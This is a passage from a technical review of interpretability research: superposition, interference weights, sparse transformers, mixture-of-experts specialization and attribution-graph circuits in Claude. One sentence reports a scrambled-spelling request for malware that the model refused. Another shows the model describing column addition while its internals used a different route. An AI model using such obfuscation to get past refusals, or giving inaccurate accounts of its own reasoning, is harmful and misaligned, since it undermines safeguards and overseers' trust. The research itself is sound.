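Training does not always assign each function its own few neurons. The network in *Compressed Computation* had to compute 4,950 functions, the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The standard version had 1,000 neurons. After training, every neuron had a substantial connection to every input, whereas the construction by Hänni and colleagues would connect each neuron to only a few inputs.

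Each of these connections had one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on the values of their connections to those inputs. The table shows what each group outputs with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs.

| Active inputs | 0.1 to both | 0.1 to first, −0.25 to second | −0.25 to first, 0.1 to second | −0.25 to both |
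|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by four gives the AND of the two inputs. For a different pair, the same neurons fall into four different groups, and the output weights combine them accordingly. Other active inputs add noise, but each group contains many neurons, so most of it averages out.

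The dense design can use every neuron for every answer, whereas the sparse one can use only the few neurons connected to both inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the noise variance is s/(dp) in the sparse design and s²/d in the dense one, where s is the number of active inputs, d is the number of neurons and p is the probability that a neuron in the sparse design is connected to a given input. The dense design is therefore less noisy when s is small compared with 1/p. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce worse solutions, some of which mostly added the two inputs together.

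Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, training spread every AND over the whole layer. The smaller network computes many more functions than it has neurons, but it has no separate circuit for any of them. Ablating one neuron would slightly change all 4,950 outputs. So a network can compute in superposition without having a separate circuit for each concept. However, the experiment made a dense solution easy, because it limited only the number of neurons and gave every output its own weight for every neuron. A network with fewer parameters to spare might need a different solution.

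### Low average error can hide constant failure

A network can also have a good average score and still get something wrong on most inputs. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a layer that reads the AND of every pair of features from a random code. There were about a trillion features, with 1,024 active at once. At one width, only about 7 in every 10²² outputs were wrong, but 85% of inputs produced at least one wrong output.

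Both figures are possible because a trillion features form about 6 × 10²³ pairs. In nearly all of these pairs, neither feature is active, and the AND is very easy to compute correctly. Most errors occur in the far fewer pairs with at least one active feature, and these pairs barely affect the average. The layer only has to be wide compared with the number of active features for the fraction of wrong outputs to be negligible. Its width also has to grow with the logarithm of the total number of features if every output is to be correct on a typical input.

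Testing on a sample of inputs can mislead in the opposite direction. In another simulation, the outputs were correct for all 4,096 sampled inputs, although the exact calculation gave an average of 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors. Errors cluster on rare inputs that the sample did not include.

Li and colleagues studied random codes, not trained ones, but they argue that anyone who claims a trained layer computes in superposition should say which standard of accuracy the layer meets. The right standard depends on what uses the outputs. Average accuracy may be enough if each wrong output does a little damage on its own. But if one wrong output ruins the next step, a network with excellent average accuracy could fail nearly every time.

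### Connections that belong to no circuit

Sharing space also creates misleading connections in the weights. For example, the three features stored in two dimensions lie at the corners of a triangle. A network that only has to copy each feature to its own output needs three connections of strength 1. But the features' directions overlap, so multiplying the weights through the two dimensions gives nine connections, including one of −0.5 from feature 1 to output 2. That connection is an interference weight, which no circuit needs and which exists only because the circuits share space.

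In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the useful connections were strongly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

In that example, the useful connections were also larger, so a researcher could ignore the small ones. This did not work in a harder example, where the network had to learn a random pattern of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions, because useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size. A better test is to remove each connection and see whether the loss rises, but ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly present all this as preliminary work, to be treated with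 low confidence.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all.

One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model can complete by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this connection has makes the prediction worse.

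They scored each connection by its effectiveness, which is how much removing it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. The connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN", because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it. When they ranked the connections by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place.

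Large weights can mislead in other ways too. One feature was active at line breaks in blocks of code. It depended on a signal from attention that the text was code, and on negative connections that kept it off at other kinds of white space. But its strongest positive connections came from positions in the text, so someone who read only these weights could conclude that it tracked position. A second path through the attention heads carried almost the opposite position signal, and the two signals added up to a nearly constant value.

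Removing interference did not reveal a small, readable program. When Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70% of connections, the loss rose by only about 0.01, from around 3.3. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Almost half of the connections in a random sample helped on average. An estimated 2.4% of connections provided 90% of the total benefit, but even that would be about 8 million connections.

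A strong connection between two features is therefore weak evidence of a circuit, even when both features are easy to interpret. Researchers also need to know whether the features are active together on real text and how the connection then affects the output. The model may still have a simpler structure despite its large number of helpful connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that this number is partly due to their choice of units, since the same model can look dense in one set of units and sparse in another.

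### Signs of error correction in large language models

Large language models are too complicated to take apart in this way, but if they compute in superposition, they should correct errors by suppressing interference while preserving features. A change along one feature's direction should then have more effect than an equally large change along a mixture of two feature directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

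They needed directions that were likely to represent features. For gender, they took the average difference in activations between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They did the same for wealth, natural languages, programming languages and other concepts, which gave 33 directions in all. They then rotated an activation in an early layer towards one of these directions, or towards a mixture of two, and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect grew quickly once the rotation passed a threshold that depended on the direction.

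Let a and b be the parts of a change that lie along two directions, each as a fraction of the change needed in that direction alone to cross a chosen threshold. The combinations that just reach the threshold roughly satisfy

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

If p is 2, a mixture has to be exactly as large as a change along one direction, so neither direction is special. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger. A response with p = 2 also cannot favor more directions than the layer has dimensions, so superposition requires a higher p.

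| p | Size of an equal mixture needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| No upper limit | 1.41 |

The median p was 2.30 for the concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, and 2.16 and 2.19 for features found by two automatic methods. Random directions, the main directions of variation in the activations, and average differences between unrelated texts all gave values between 1.97 and 2.02. For the concept directions, p also stayed above 2 in the other five models and with different layers, texts and measures of change. It fell steadily to 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the concept directions towards random ones.

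The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, a mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a change along a single concept direction. The true effect may be stronger, because these directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions but fell to 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones.

This is better evidence of error correction than the earlier observation that small changes hardly affect a model's output, since it shows that the model treats likely features differently from other directions. But the model might instead be pulling unusual activations back towards their normal range, without correcting individual features. Even a model that does correct individual features could process them with a dense circuit like the pairwise-AND network's.

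Researchers also cannot find a model's features just by searching for directions with a high p. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

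## Networks trained or built to have separate parts

In an ordinary network, useful connections are mixed with interference, and the features are hard to find. One way to avoid this is to train a network under constraints that keep its parts separate. Researchers can then study any small circuits that training produces, although an ordinary network may do the same tasks differently.

### Training with nearly all weights at zero

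Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

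Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained the switches to keep the task error low with as few nodes as possible, and froze each switched-off node at its average value. The switches stay the same for every prompt, so each circuit uses the same nodes on every example of its task.

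The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. However, Gao and colleagues measured size by counting edges, the nonzero weights between the nodes they kept, and this favors sparse models. In a dense model, ten nodes that feed into ten others have 100 edges, even if only a few matter. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on short stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was slight.

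Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. A circuit could still do its task when everything else in the model was frozen at its average value, and the model did the task much worse when only the circuit was removed. This is good evidence of localisation but not of specificity, because they didn't measure how removing a circuit affected other tasks.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

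The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

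This circuit is a complete account of how the model can do the task, but its parts also connect to the rest of the network. The two neurons and two attention channels at the center of the circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes respond to a single concept across all the training data.

A second task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head raises the score of the double bracket when this average is high, which is a sign of a nested list.

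An average is an unreliable way to store depth. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets in 20 tokens and a flat list has one. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without adding opening brackets, its average also falls to 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model makes this error on long lists. They could also get it to misclassify a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. The model doesn't keep a discrete count of open brackets, though its behavior on short lists might suggest that it does.

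Gao and colleagues produced the published diagram of the bracket circuit, which has only seven nodes and four edges, partly by hand. They checked that another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons seemed redundant, then removed them and rescaled two activations to compensate.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A search through thousands of nodes might find a combination that does a task even if the full model does it another way. Drori tested for this with a nonsense task. The pruned model was given a sentence that began with "when", a name and an action, and had to continue it with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. Circuits are easier to find for real tasks, but a small and accurate circuit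 doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Pruned circuits can also generalize differently from the model they came from. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people have different genders, such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". On such prompts, a circuit can find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. If Mia becomes Peter, these rules give different pronouns, and only the first rule is correct. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target accuracy on the original prompts, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender ones.

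Part of the problem is that a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before using them. After pruning removes most of the signal, this step amplifies what remains, so a few minor nodes can produce a confident answer. When Drori kept the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger but did not reliably generalize better.

Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would also fail a stricter test, in which every node outside the circuit takes values from other, randomly chosen inputs. The bracket circuit is better supported than most, because it was used to predict an unexpected failure that then appeared in the unpruned model.

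### A claim about 106 Python concepts

*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) makes the much broader claim that one of OpenAI's sparse models has dedicated circuitry for all 106 Python constructs tested. These were 43 types of syntax (such as loops and import statements) and 63 built-in objects (such as `print` and `list`).

Wilam looked for neurons that are active whenever a concept is present. The "neurons" here are the 2,048 numbers that each MLP block adds to the residual stream. For the `for` loop, for example, Wilam combined the loop with different built-in objects and generated 50 programs for each combination. Wilam measured each neuron only at a program's last token and counted it as active for a combination if its value exceeded a threshold in a set share of the 50 programs. The loop's "universal circuit" was the set of neurons active for every combination.

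All 106 concepts had at least one such neuron at every threshold. Wilam correctly argues that random sets of neurons would have had no neurons in common across so many combinations. But a neuron active on all Python code would also be in every intersection, without representing any particular concept.

A neuron might respond to the word "break" and not to breaking out of a loop. To control for this, Wilam wrote programs that contained the word only in a comment, a string or a variable name, and counted neurons as "concept-only" if they were active for the real construct but not for these programs. This is a sensible way to separate a word from its syntactic role, but 48 of the 106 concepts have no distinctive keyword, so they had no such control.

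The results with the control are much weaker than the main claim. The headline figure, that up to 62.5% of the most active neurons in a circuit are concept-only, comes from the highest threshold in one layer. There, the circuits for six simple statements, such as `import` and `break`, contain 16 neurons in total. Ten of these are concept-only, an average of fewer than two per statement. At the same setting, the circuits for 34 built-in objects contain 36 neurons in total, none of them concept-only.

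The number of combinations is also wrong, since 43 × 63 is 2,709, not the 1,276 given in the paper. The stated total of 63,800 programs, at 50 per combination, matches the smaller number, so more than half of the combinations seem to be missing. If so, each intersection covered fewer contexts than the paper describes, which would make it easier for a neuron to remain in it.

*CSP-Atlas* lists candidate neurons for some kinds of syntax but hardly any for built-in objects. Wilam acknowledges not ablating any of the neurons, so the paper doesn't show that the model uses them.

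### Explaining one weight at a time

If a sparse network is made of simple parts, its individual weights should be explainable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by ablation. They set one weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places.

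They then tested the rule by removing the weight everywhere and restoring it only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text, which excluded rules such as "always". Finally, they scored each rule on ten new pieces of text and counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule's average score was reliably high.

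| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these figures. Even so, the gap between Drori's two models is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain.

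One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters almost entirely at the words "import" and "from". This evidence is causal, unlike that in *CSP-Atlas*, but the rule tests only for the words, not for an actual import statement. Nine weights feed a neuron that responds to numbers. Several of them matter for numbers of different lengths, such as one or three digits, but the neuron's overall label, "detects digits", doesn't include this distinction.

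Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. Some of these may have a function that the rules couldn't express, since a rule could use only nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored very badly until the rules could use the previous eight tokens, and then passed easily. Rules also describe only when a weight matters, so knowing that a weight matters at "import" doesn't tell us what it does there or which computation it belongs to.

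The low rates for dense models are harder to interpret. A dense model spreads its computation across far more weights, so only a few have a large effect on their own. It could still contain well-defined mechanisms that each involve many weights, and parameter decomposition is a way to look for them.

### Whether experts are specialists

Many large language models already have separate parts, mainly to save computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer has 128 experts and the router chooses eight. A selector like this router makes it easier to store many circuits in one network. If each expert handled one concept, these models would nearly be libraries of concept circuits.

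Researchers disagree about whether experts specialize even in broad subjects. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that is active in every domain. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes the router's choices to the geometry of the model's activations, which may or may not follow subject matter.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that experts are specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language). A language model read the 20 passages in which an expert had the largest effect and described the expert's role. In most cases, another language model could use this description to tell whether the expert was active in new passages. But an expert's strongest examples might all involve LaTeX brackets even if the expert is mostly used for other things.

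They also compared how well single neurons in experts and in dense models could identify each of 58 concepts. Neurons in experts did better, especially in models whose routers choose a smaller fraction of the experts. However, they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so some of the advantage may come from the router having already sorted the text.

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the combined output of the experts in one layer, so they didn't have to choose categories in advance. Because that output is a weighted sum, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 62% of features had a single dominant expert, defined as one that provided at least a fifth of the total contribution, and another 23% had two. Most pairs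 of experts had almost no dominated features in common. One expert mainly produced features for Java and Android code, another for web pages, and a third for geography and weather.

So most features depend heavily on one or two experts. But with a million features and only 128 experts, the average expert in this layer dominates about 9,000 features. An expert for Java is still much broader than a circuit for one concept in Java.

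Other experts may not specialize in a single subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. All 20 would fall into one group if the expert specialized in one subject, and into about 17 groups if the features were assigned at random. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller model. Experts therefore have some theme, but each also handles several unrelated things.

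Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why unrelated features share an expert. First, these features are rarely active together, so they cause little interference. Second, training usually penalizes a router for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to avoid the penalty. In that case, the mixing could be a side effect of training that brings no benefit to the model.

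Specialization may be clearer at the level of neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied six mixture-of-experts models. It ranked the neurons in each layer, across all experts, by how much they contributed on text from a domain such as medicine or code, then compared the top 6.25% for different samples of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. Neurons important for only one domain were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also held neurons for other domains.

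This explains how earlier studies could reach opposite conclusions. A router can favor certain experts for medical text without any of them being purely medical. But "domain" is again much broader than "concept", and the neurons also depend on the form of the task. When the task changed from multiple choice to free text on the same subject, the overlap was only about 35%, whereas a reusable circuit for a medical concept should be active in both formats.

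### From sparse networks to dense ones

Sparse training can't simply replace ordinary training. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and a matrix with a few scattered nonzero weights wastes most of that capacity. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say it is still difficult to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

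Sparse models therefore matter more as evidence about dense models than as replacements for them. A small circuit in a sparse model proves that a transformer can do a task that way, but a dense model may do it differently, because training a model to use few connections may change its method as well as make the method easier to see.

Some evidence suggests that dense models use a method similar to the sparse model's. Dense models of comparable ability also fail on long nested lists, as they would if they used a similar averaging circuit. But other methods could have the same weakness, so this is only suggestive.

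For a more direct comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model represents both features in a form the bridges can translate, but not that it computes or uses them through the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

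A dense network can hold a compressed version of a sparse one. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active at once. These neurons were much easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss. They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 20 dense neurons carried most of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including body parts and expressions of time.

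This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts, and the sparse features came from training on real text instead of being designed by hand. However, the dense layer learned from a sparse one, so it always had a sparse computation to compress, which an ordinary dense layer might not have.

Sparse models are perhaps most useful for testing the tools that researchers apply to dense models, because researchers know the correct answer. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the sparse layer and checked how closely each tool recovered the directions that the layer's neurons write to the residual stream. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. Both tools had the right number of features and the right number active at once, numbers that researchers don't know for an ordinary language model.

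## What traced circuits look like in ordinary language models

In an ordinary language model, researchers have to find features before they can trace a circuit. Anthropic's interpretability team did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The team drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to a particular output and the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of examples.

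### Building an attribution graph

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders that each imitate a single MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the blocks together. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated output of that layer's block and of every later block. If x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, the features at that layer and the imitated output of its block are

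a₃ = f(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where E and D are learned matrices and f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes inaccurate outputs, and it also penalizes active features, so that only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer research model with the transcoder and tested it on prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. The most likely next token stayed the same only half the time. To trace a particular prompt, they therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each head takes from each position. With these changes, the output exactly matches the original model's on that prompt,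 and each feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight to a later feature. The later feature's total input is the sum of these contributions.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the unimportant ones. They decide which to keep by estimating how much each feature influences the output along every path. Shares of influence multiply along a path. For example, if "Texas" features provide half the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" features provide 40% of the input to "Texas", "Dallas" accounts for 20% of "say Austin" along that path. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behavior. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

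The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because it describes the transcoder's version of the computation. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in Claude itself, for instance by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the output respond as predicted. In the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Predictions were much worse many layers downstream than a few. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the experimenters hold activations fixed in the layers where they intervene. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in Claude's output as the most important evidence.

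Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops wherever one is important. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude for malware, Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why Claude refused.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized this answer from a similar sentence, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that favor naming a capital. Together these activate "say Austin" features. "Dallas" features also have a direct connection to "Austin".

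The interventions supported the two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude give answers that were not capitals.

To change the intermediate state from Texas to California, the researchers first found features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Swapping in some places that are not US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

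This is good evidence that Claude represents the state as an intermediate step. The features for naming a capital seem to be a general part of the circuit, since they work with both Texas and California. But Claude must also store which capital belongs to which state, so the circuit seems to combine general and state-specific parts.

A transcoder could also match Claude's activations while getting the steps wrong. Suppose a model computes B from A in layer 5 and C from B in layer 10. A cross-layer feature that detects A can write B into layer 5 and C into layer 10 by itself. This produces the correct outputs with one active feature instead of several, so the penalty on active features favors it. But the graph then shows A leading directly to C, even though removing B from the real model would also remove C.

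*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of error in a toy model of logical operations, where the true circuit is known, and presents preliminary evidence from real language models that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders can lead to very different circuits for the same behavior. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible example with a prompt about Copenhagen. Separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. This kind of error is less likely for the Texas step, because the swap to California changed the answer of Claude itself.

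The Dallas example is also a selected success. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organizations have since replicated and extended the method. But tracing more circuits is not everyone's priority. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind was giving up the goal of complete understanding in favor of methods it could test on concrete safety problems.

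### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the graph for each language, some features represented the idea of an opposite, some represented smallness, and others tracked the language of the prompt. The features for opposites and smallness were largely the same in all three languages.

The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they swapped in features for "hot", also from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot". When they replaced the language features, Claude gave the original answer in a different language. However, the synonym experiment worked only when the new features were unnaturally strong, about four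 times as active as in their original prompt.

This is evidence of reuse, since the same features do the same job in three languages. But the sharing is only partial. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, and only 10 mattered enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. English seems to be the default, because the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to its translations.

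These graphs leave out an important step because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The "opposite" features seem to lead from "small" to "large" partly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to. This is a serious weakness for circuits that depend on attention. For an induction circuit, the graph shows that Claude repeats a name from earlier in the text, but not that the heads located the name by matching the word before it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* introduced a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and include these explanations in attribution graphs.

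The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the transcoder got larger, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, called feature absorption, a broad feature fails to activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles because those two have their own features.

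The apparent number of concept-specific circuits therefore depends partly on the size of the transcoder. A larger transcoder may split a general mechanism into many narrow features, which makes it look more specific and less consistent than it is. Grouping the features by hand can correct this, but then the researchers decide which features belong to the same concept.

### Adding by rough size and last digit

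Addition is a useful test case because researchers can run a model on every problem of a given size and see exactly when each feature is active. Three research groups have done such work and described their findings very differently.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they determine the answer. For example, if the first path narrows the sum down to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

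The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table. The architecture requires some intermediate step of this kind, because a single feature that receives only separate signals from two digits can't detect all the pairs that add up to 5 without also responding to other pairs. Each digit adds its own contribution to the feature's total input, so the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, and the feature will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model can avoid this by recognizing particular pairs first and combining them in a later layer.

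Interventions suggest that the separate paths are real, though the diagram doesn't predict every effect exactly. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the features for the last digit of the sum but mostly didn't affect the estimate of its size. Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

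When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the columns and carrying the 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues then found the "6 + 9" feature in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 should be from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is strong evidence that the model reuses the feature, because it does the same calculation in both places.

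### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined neurons in four open models, including Llama3-8B. They used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the MLP computation.

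Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, but also those of about 30 other numbers. Another neuron might respond whenever the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". Each rule adds a little to the right answer's score, which ends up highest because more of the rules contribute to it.

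An automatic method assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. It matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated the neuron most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covered. The overlap didn't have to be complete, and people had chosen the types of rule after looking at the neurons. But the rules also predicted the effects of ablation. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Removing neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

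The model's mistakes only partly fit this account. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer rules to cover the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than the ones it got right, but slightly more did. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons contributed less in total to the right answer, either because they weren't active when they should have been or because their contributions were too weak.

Arithmetic is therefore localised, but different problems use different combinations of neurons rather than a single fixed circuit. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were important for that operator alone, so the neurons are only partly specific to an operator.

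### Numbers on a set of dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they found that the representation of a number a is roughly a combination of a straight line and several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

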